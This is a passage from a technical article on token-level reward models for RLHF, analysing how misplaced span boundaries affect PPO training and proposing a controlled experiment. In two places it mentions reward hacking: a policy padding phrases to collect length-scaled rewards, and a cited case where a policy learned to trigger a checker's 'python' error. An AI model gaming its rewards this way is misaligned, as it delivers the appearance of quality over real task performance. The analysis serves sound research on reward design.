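Misses can do more than slow learning, even when they are evenly spread. If the token rewards shrink but the penalty for moving away from the initial model doesn't, the trained model ends up closer to the initial one. Gupta and Joshi list such a penalty and a fixed training budget as conditions under which random errors lower final accuracy. Text2Grad's training has both, but it also adjusts the strength of the penalty as it runs. This may compensate for rewards that are too small overall, but not for an imbalance between praise and criticism.

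Some wrong rewards may even be harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that errors on very unlikely outputs have almost no effect. It also proves that a low reward for a mediocre output can speed up learning, because the policy might otherwise settle on that output. These results show that the damage from an error depends on what the policy tends to write, which neither precision nor recall takes into account. The proofs concern rewards for whole outputs, so they don't show which token errors are safe.

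### How advantages carry a reward to earlier tokens

PPO doesn't apply a token's reward to that token alone. Without a value model, the advantage in Text2Grad is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the reward of token $k$. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. The smoothing factor $\lambda$ reduces their weight further, and when there is a value model, it sets how far the calculation relies on the actual later rewards instead of the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues give 0.95 as a typical value for the product. The weight of a reward then halves about every 13.5 tokens. On the summaries, the mean span is 8.6 tokens for good spans and 6.9 for poor ones, so a reward typically reaches well past the beginning of its own span.

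Token 18 in the example is the last token of a poor span, and its reference reward is −1. The good span at 22–29 adds 5.48 and the poor span at 36–38 subtracts 1.13, so its advantage is −1 + 5.48 − 1.13 = +3.35. Training on this answer would make a poor token more likely even though the boundaries are perfect. The table below compares the advantages from the reference rewards with those from the reward model's predictions.

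| Token | Reference reward | Predicted reward | Advantage from reference | Advantage from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −1 | 0 | −3.69 | −4.16 |
| 18 | −1 | −1 | +3.35 | −1.40 |
| 22 | +1 | −1 | +5.34 | +2.83 |
| 29 | +1 | +1 | −0.99 | +1.00 |
| 37 | −1 | 0 | −1.95 | 0.00 |

The predictions give token 18 a negative advantage only because the predicted poor span is too long. Token 22's reward has the wrong sign, but its advantage is positive because of the good tokens after it.

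Because rewards spread only backwards, marking a span's start too late also does less harm than marking its end too early. The reward model misses token 11, at the start of a span, but the token still gets a strongly negative advantage from the marked part that follows. If the model had instead missed the last tokens of the span, the marked part couldn't have affected them. No reward spreads to the missed span at tokens 36–38, since no marked text follows it.

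Wang and colleagues calculate that a reward 20 tokens before the end of an answer has about 2.8 times the weight it would have if the whole reward came at the end. They count this as a strength of token rewards, and it is when the reward is in the right place, but a misplaced reward gets the same extra weight.

### What a value model corrects

The value model predicts the discounted sum of rewards before the policy writes each token. In the simpler of the two formulas in Text2Grad's pseudocode, PPO calculates the advantage by subtracting this prediction from the actual sum. With a discount of 0.95, the text after token 18 contributes +4.35 and token 18 itself contributes −1, for a total of 3.35. If the value model predicted the later rewards correctly but predicted a reward of 0 for token 18, its prediction would be 4.35. The advantage would then be 3.35 − 4.35 = −1, which is the token's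 own reward.

If the value model also predicted that token 18 would be poor, the advantage would be 0. This can be reasonable, because the word "editor" is largely determined after "finding a good", so most of the penalty should go to the word that began the phrase.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes the advantage as a way to reduce variance, the random differences between updates. Even without a value model, the +3.35 is less harmful than it looks. If the later text doesn't depend on token 18, a neutral word in its place would have received +4.35. Over many answers, the poor word therefore becomes less likely relative to its alternatives, but the policy needs more samples to learn this.

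*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that grade individual reasoning steps. Some training labels for these models depend on how the policy continues after a step. A wrong step can get credit because the policy later corrects the error, and a correct step can be penalized because later reasoning fails.

The value model can't correct the reward model's mistakes, because it learns from the same predicted rewards. If the reward model always penalizes the two neutral words after a poor phrase, an accurate value model will predict those two extra penalties as soon as the phrase begins. Those two words then get an advantage near zero, and the extra penalty goes to the word that started the phrase, so the policy avoids the phrase more strongly than it should.

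### Longer spans get larger penalties

Every token in a poor span gets the same penalty, so the span's total penalty grows with its length. Poor spans in the summaries range from 1 to 22 tokens. A two-token wrong date gets a total of −2 and a 12-token clumsy clause gets −12, although the date may be the worse fault.

An over-wide span increases the penalty in the same way. If a fault covers six tokens and the reward model adds three neutral ones at the end, the total goes from −6 to −9. Without a value model, the extra tokens also raise the penalty on the fault's first token by 40%, from 5.30 to 7.40. Wang and colleagues found that under 3% of GPT-4o's annotations were incorrect, and that these were mainly loosely justified or overly broad spans. A reward model that imitates GPT-4o could learn to make the same errors.

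The policy could also exploit the length effect by padding phrases. With each word counted as one token, "200 page unpublished novel" earns +4, while "200 page long and so far unpublished novel" earns +8 if the reward model quotes the whole phrase. The penalty for moving away from the initial model discourages this but doesn't remove the incentive.

### Which errors average out

Suppose a poor phrase has six tokens, and the reward model ends its span two tokens early half the time and two tokens late the other half. The total penalty averages −6, the same as with correct boundaries. The first four tokens each get −1 on average, while the last two and the two tokens after the phrase each get −0.5. Different words usually follow the phrase in different answers, so no particular word after it gets a consistent penalty.

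If the span always ends two tokens late, the total is −8 every time, and averaging over more samples doesn't change that. The error is worse if the extra tokens are often the same ones. For example, a reward model that always includes the full stop after a poor phrase would teach the policy to avoid ending sentences there. As *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out, some reward errors change which policy is optimal, and more training can't fix that.

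In experiments with rewards for whole answers, random errors can do much less harm than errors the policy learns to exploit. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. However, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed. In another study, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the policy learned to trigger the error. A misplaced boundary is unlikely to be this easy to exploit.

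*VIMPO* (2026) tested a training method in which rewards reach the policy only through a value estimate. Reversing 25% of the rewards lowered the method's scores, but it still did better than GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The paper suggests that the value estimate makes the policy less sensitive to individual wrong rewards, though the test doesn't isolate this cause.

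### Possible remedies

The simplest way to correct a consistent boundary error is to move the boundary. If spans on a held-out test set usually end two tokens late, the training program can remove the last two tokens from each predicted span. This wouldn't help if late and early ends were equally common.

A more general correction changes the size of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) uses a table of error rates, like the three-by-three table above, to calculate substitute rewards that equal the true rewards on average. In the example, the substitutes are +2.25 for a token marked good, −2.75 for one marked poor and +0.46 for an unmarked one. A neutral token then averages (18 × 0.46 − 3 × 2.75) / 21, which is zero apart from rounding. A poor token averages −1, because the larger penalties make up for the missed ones.

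The larger numbers also increase the variance, so the policy needs more samples. A table based on 40 tokens would be far too unreliable for real training. The method assumes that the error rate depends only on a token's true label, but boundary errors cluster at the edges of spans. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose similar corrections for whole-answer rewards and acknowledge that some bias remains when errors depend on the content.

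Dividing each token's reward by the span's length makes the span's total reward independent of its length. A poor span of ten tokens then gets −0.1 per token and −1 in total. Marking too wide a span no longer increases the total penalty, but it does reduce the penalty on the words that are actually poor. Division also makes the reward depend on how the model splits its spans. If the model marked the same ten tokens as ten one-token spans, the total would be −10 instead of −1, so the program should merge neighbouring spans first.

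Confidence weights reduce the rewards near uncertain boundaries. The training program could run the reward model ten times on the same answer and give each token its average reward. A word that six runs mark as poor and four leave unmarked gets −0.6, while a word that all ten mark as poor gets −1. Wang and colleagues report that a single pass of the reward model accounts for nearly all of Text2Grad's 9–11% increase in training time, so ten passes would slow training considerably. If the model makes the same boundary error in every run, the weights won't reduce the misplaced rewards.

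Weights can also come from the policy. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the policy on its own answer twice, once with the information that a checker uses and once without it. The more a token's predicted probabilities differ between the two passes, the larger its share of that checker's advantage. This produces graded weights without marked spans. Other methods spread a whole-answer score over the answer's tokens using the reward model's attention weights or each token's estimated contribution. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) warns that attention may not reflect what caused the score, and that estimated contributions can be sensitive to errors in the score.

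Widening each span to a clause or sentence removes small boundary errors. Suppose the example has one clause at tokens 11–21 and another at 22–30, and the program assigns each span to the clause that contains most of it. The reference poor span at 11–18 and the predicted one at 14–23 both become 11–21, and both good spans become 22–30. This removes the two wrong-sign rewards, but the span at 36–38 is still missed. Widening also gives tokens 19–21 a reward of −1 and token 30 a reward of +1, even when the reward model is perfect.

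*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) gives each sentence one weighted reward at its last token. This reward counts towards the advantage of every earlier token. The paper argues that a single token often carries too little meaning to score accurately, and that even people find it hard to label individual tokens. Sentence-level rewards work less well when a sentence contains both good and poor phrases. If both clauses in the example were in the same sentence, they would share a single reward.

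## Checking whether better localisation trains better models

Wang and colleagues trained policies on the reward model's imperfect spans, and these policies still did better than ones trained with ordinary PPO, which uses a single score for each answer.

| Task and measure | Starting model | Ordinary PPO | Text2Grad without critiques | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
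| Open questions, AlpacaEval | 22.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Code, average pass rate | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a human-written one, allowing gaps. AlpacaEval is the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to those of a reference model. The code score is the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over four test sets. Text2Grad also beat ordinary PPO when both used Mistral-7B as the policy, scoring 29.4 against 19.6 on AlpacaEval and 0.24 against 0.23 on ROUGE-L.

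Low overlap didn't prevent gains. On the open questions, the policy improved by 12 points even though the reward model had missed most of the poor tokens.

The advantage over ordinary PPO is less certain, because Wang and colleagues report one score per method and no range across training runs. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so if each counts as a simple win or loss, chance can move a score of 35 by about three points. In the text, they also report a gain of 6.7 ROUGE-L points over PPO, but their table shows 2.9. The 6.7-point gain is over DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

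The comparison also changes both where the rewards are placed and what the reward model learned from. For summaries and open questions, PPO's reward model learned from preference pairs, while Text2Grad's learned from GPT-4o's annotations. Any advantage for Text2Grad may therefore come from GPT-4o's better judgements rather than from the placement of the rewards. A fairer control would add up Text2Grad's token rewards and give the total at the last token. Wang and colleagues analyse this case mathematically but don't report a training run with it.

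### The same judgements in different places

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) ran such a control in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. They trained translation models using the error spans that xCOMET marks. In one run, they rewarded each token according to the severity of its error, and in the other they rewarded the whole translation with a weighted average of the same severities.

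Token rewards gave better results with all three models tested. On English–German news and other texts from 2024, Tower, a language model specialised in translation, improved from 72.4 to 74.7 on the automatic quality metric COMET22. The other two models gained about one point. COMET22 belongs to the same family of metrics as xCOMET, so it may share some of xCOMET's biases.

Human ratings were less clear. On 200 translations of mostly short texts, two professional translators gave the token-level run an average of 61.5 out of 100 and a run trained with xCOMET's ordinary whole-translation score 62.2. On the longer texts from 2024, the token-level run scored 82.6, 2.3 points higher than the other run, and the longest texts gained most. This makes sense, because a single score for a long text leaves more words that could be at fault. The token-level run made these gains even though *In the Blind*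 found that few of xCOMET's spans overlapped human ones.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* contains a similar control for general questions. Two policies were trained with the same reward model, but one received each sentence's reward at the end of that sentence and the other received the combined reward at the end of the answer. A judge model preferred the first policy's answers 55.8% of the time, or 53.4% after correcting for length. With 805 questions, the corrected figure could be due to chance.

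The same paper also shows how finer rewards can fail. Its researchers used a reward model trained on whole answers to score the text up to each sentence end, and took the change in score as that sentence's reward. The policy trained with the proper sentence-level reward model beat the resulting policy 76.5% of the time. It beat the model before reinforcement learning 79.1% of the time, and a policy trained with the whole-answer reward model scoring only complete answers 58.5% of the time. Judging by these win rates, splitting the score into sentence rewards lost most of the benefit of training. The researchers suggest that a reward model trained on complete answers makes errors on incomplete ones.

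### Why overlap did not predict the better policy

Text2Grad's version without critiques tests localisation more directly. In this version, GPT-4o listed good and poor spans without first reasoning about the answer or writing a critique, and the reward model learned to do the same.

On the open questions, the reward model with critiques had a lower token F1 for both poor spans (0.30 against 0.37) and good spans (0.52 against 0.60), but it trained the better policy. On code, F1 for poor spans was almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.76, but the policies ended 6.9 points apart, and the reward model without critiques left its policy below its starting point. A clearly higher F1 went with a better policy only on summaries.

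The marks can still matter, because the policy never sees the critique and only the marked spans become rewards. If the other training settings were the same, the difference between the policies came from the marks or from chance between runs.

A likely explanation is that F1 measures agreement with GPT-4o, which chooses worse spans when it doesn't reason first. A reward model can then score well by matching badly chosen spans and still train a worse policy. Wang and colleagues report that 95.7% of the spans labelled poor in summaries were accurate with critiques and 92.9% without. They don't say whether they scored both reward models against the same reference. If each had its own, the two F1 scores aren't comparable.

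Precision for poor tokens fits the results better. It was higher with critiques on all three datasets, as one would expect if false penalties do the most damage. But with only three datasets, a measure unrelated to policy quality would still match the policy results on all three one time in eight. The paper also reports four measures, precision and recall for each label, which raises the chance that at least one would match. Precision for good tokens moved in the opposite direction to policy quality on summaries.

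Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap on summaries to "boundary effects" in the version without critiques, by which they mean its accuracy was lower for very short and very long spans. They didn't test what happens when a span starts or ends in the wrong place.

### The same spans with different rewards

Other ablations on the summaries changed how the rewards were assigned.

| Reward design | ROUGE-L |
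|---|---|
| A label for each token, with about 70% of tokens good or poor | 0.196 |
| Full reward for nouns and verbs in a span, a fifth for other words | 0.237 |
| Reward falling from 1.0 to 0.1 along the span | 0.253 |
| Human feedback, equal reward within a span | 0.286 |
| GPT-4o's critiques and spans, equal reward within a span | 0.291 |

Labelling most tokens removed nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning, since the starting model already scored 0.195. This suggests that many of those labels were noise. But the run also used a different annotation method and amount of reward, so it doesn't show how much of the lost benefit was due to labels in the wrong positions. Human feedback and the full method differ by only 0.005, which could easily be chance.

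The two weighting schemes are more informative. They change the rewards inside a span but not its boundaries or label, so every localisation score stays the same. ROUGE-L still fell below ordinary PPO's 0.262. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors in identifying nouns and verbs, and to greater variance when the first tokens get most of the reward. A simpler explanation is that the rewards became too small. With the falling weights, a six-token span gets a total of 3.3 instead of 6, while the penalty for moving away from the initial model still applies. A run with the weights scaled back up to a total of 6 would test this.

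Ramos and colleagues found the same sensitivity in translation when they trained an English–French model on xCOMET's spans with five different reward scales. Three of the scales show the range of results.

| Correct | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, reached 86.0, so the same kind of span feedback could produce a gain, no gain or a clear loss depending on the reward scale. The best and worst scales were five points apart, while switching from one averaged score to token rewards gained only about one point in the same experiment. A study of localisation therefore has to keep the reward scale fixed, or it may measure the effect of the scale instead.

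### Designs that need less precise boundaries

Using fixed units such as sentences avoids the problem of free boundaries but doesn't guarantee a better policy. As one of their baselines, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to judge each clause or sentence of a summary, and each block of a program, as correct or incorrect. It had an F1 of 78% on summaries and 81% on code. The policies trained with it scored 0.254 on summaries and 60.3 on code, both below ordinary PPO. The F1 scores measure how well the model labels units with given boundaries, not how well it finds the boundaries.

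Even sentences need a program to find where they end, since a full stop can also belong to a decimal number or a line of code. *Sentence-level Reward Model* compares three sizes of the network that splits the text. The smallest network split the text worst and led to the worst policy. The largest was only 0.06 percentage points better than the middle one and took 19.7% more training time. This is the closest published test of how boundaries alone affect training, and it suggests that better boundaries help only up to a point. But the same network also prepares the reward model's training data, so poor splits may have made the rewards less accurate. The paper gives no boundary score for the three networks, so nobody can plot policy quality against boundary precision.

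CH-Wang and colleagues turned spans into preference pairs rather than token rewards. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct its own answer with the annotator's marks and reasons, and had it rewrite one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Each step produced a pair consisting of the text before and after the edit, with the edited text preferred. The 277 answers yielded 1,303 pairs. An automatic check on how much the text had changed rejected sequences with several edits in one step.

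They then trained the same Llama model on different kinds of pairs. Four people made 263 comparisons between the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and a judge model made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The results are given as Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points.

| Training pairs | Elo from people | Elo from the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 1383 | 1355 |
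| two sampled answers, ranked by a person | 1465 | 1376 |
| original answer and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| original answer and full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| single edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| single edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

Under the usual Elo formula, the 169-point lead over ranked answers means winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% interval for this lead runs from 4 to 247 points. The human ratings can't separate the four kinds of edited pairs, because the intervals for their differences from the best model all include zero. The runs on edited pairs started from a model fine-tuned on the full rewrites, but the run on ranked answers did not. This difference probably explains little of the lead, because that fine-tuning alone gave a rating of 1377, no better than the starting model's.

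A rough boundary should do less harm in this design. If an annotator marks "a good editor" instead of "finding a good editor", the rewriting model can still change the whole phrase, and training compares the two complete versions. The method also worked even though annotators rarely agreed on exact spans. But CH-Wang and colleagues didn't try shifted spans, random spans or written reasons without any spans, so their results show that this kind of feedback is useful but not how much of the benefit depends on accurate marks.

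The choice of spans may matter more than their exact edges. The judge model rated a model trained on 277 single edits from anywhere in the answer at 1602, and one trained on 277 edits of the first disliked span at 1435. A reward model that reliably finds only the earliest fault in each answer might have a similar weakness.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to move span boundaries while keeping everything else the same. Studies of whole-answer training show how to add noise in controlled amounts. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) adds random noise at three strengths to the reward values and finds that quality falls gradually. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), noisy training data lowered accuracy by 8–10%, and random annotations left the model well below its starting point. These results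 don't show how a shifted span would affect training, because most of its tokens may still have the right reward.

An experiment on spans could work as follows.

1. **Choose the tasks.** Use summaries, where Text2Grad's spans are short, and code, where hidden tests can judge the policy without relying on the annotator.
2. **Mark new answers during training.** The policy keeps writing new answers, so a fixed set of reference spans isn't enough. Wang and colleagues paid about $0.0016 per summary for GPT-4o's annotations. Four passes over 5,000 posts would then cost about $32 per run, although waiting for GPT-4o would slow training.
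3. **Shift the spans.** Move both ends by one, three or five tokens in the same direction, so that the length and the total reward stay the same. In one set of runs, choose the direction at random for each span. In another, always shift the span later, because consistent errors don't average out.
4. **Drop spans and flip labels.** Do each in separate runs, at rates that give the same token F1 as the shifts.
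5. **Add controls.** Train one policy on unaltered spans, one on spans of the same lengths and labels at random positions, and one on the unaltered total at the last token.
6. **Keep the budget fixed.** Use the same prompts, number of answers, reward scale and sampling settings.
7. **Repeat the runs.** Use at least five random seeds for each condition and two different starting models.
8. **Plot the results.** Compare the policy's quality on new prompts with each localisation score, and show the spread across seeds.

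Shifts of one to five tokens cover errors that real systems make. *DAMASHA* (2025) describes a system that finds AI-written passages in mixed texts, and most of its boundary errors were a few tokens long. The system's strict span score was 0.45, but its accuracy was 0.82 when spans with an IoU of 0.5 counted as correct.

The random-position control is necessary because a policy can improve even when its rewards carry no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, and one gained more than the other. A researcher who tests only one starting model could mistake a quirk of that model for an effect of the spans.

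Sampling settings can also hide the effect. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes a model's answers less varied, reduced Qwen3 8B's best reward from 0.900 to 0.803. According to the paper, equal numbers of training steps also don't guarantee equal numbers of generated tokens, so the experiment should record both.

The table below shows why the rates in step 4 should match on token F1. It assumes that every span has six tokens, that good and poor spans are equally common, and that shifted spans run only into neutral text.

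| Change | Token F1 | Exact match F1 | Any overlap F1 | Marked tokens with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shift by 1 token | 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 | none |
| drop 2 of every 7 spans | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | none |
| flip 1 of every 6 labels | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 17% |
| shift by 3 tokens | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | none |
| drop 2 of every 3 spans | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| flip half of the labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

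A shift of five tokens would lower token F1 to 0.17. Flipping half the labels at random makes the average reward for every token zero, so the policy should learn nothing useful about quality, but dropping two-thirds of the spans leaves every remaining reward correct. If the policies differ as much as this suggests, token F1 alone can't predict the result of training.

Shifting the spans would test how strictly to score them. If a one-token shift did no harm, exact match would be too strict for this purpose, and if a three-token shift did serious harm, counting any overlap would be too lenient. Dropping spans would test Wang and colleagues' claim that precision matters more than recall. Dropping two of every seven spans leaves precision at 1.00 and lowers recall to 0.71, while a one-token shift lowers both to 0.83. If the claim is right, the policy trained with dropped spans should do better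 than the one trained with spans shifted by one token.

The two directions of shift, two rates each for dropping and flipping, and the three controls give 13 conditions. Running each with five seeds and two starting models makes 130 runs on the summaries. The annotations would cost about $4,200 at Wang and colleagues' prices, and computing time would probably cost more. A cheaper version could alter the spans marked by an existing reward model, but that model's own errors would then add to the artificial ones.

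Artificial errors may also differ from those of real reward models, so a second test should compare two real models. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector of made-up content with and without an extra reward for span F1. That reward raised span F1 from 44.4 to 50.4 but barely changed F1 for whole-answer verdicts (77.4 to 78.1). Training one policy with each detector's token rewards would show whether six points of span F1 matter when the verdicts are almost equally good. HARPO's own policy reward can't show this because its penalty is the share of the answer that the detector marks, so a span of the right length in the wrong place gets the same penalty as a correct one.
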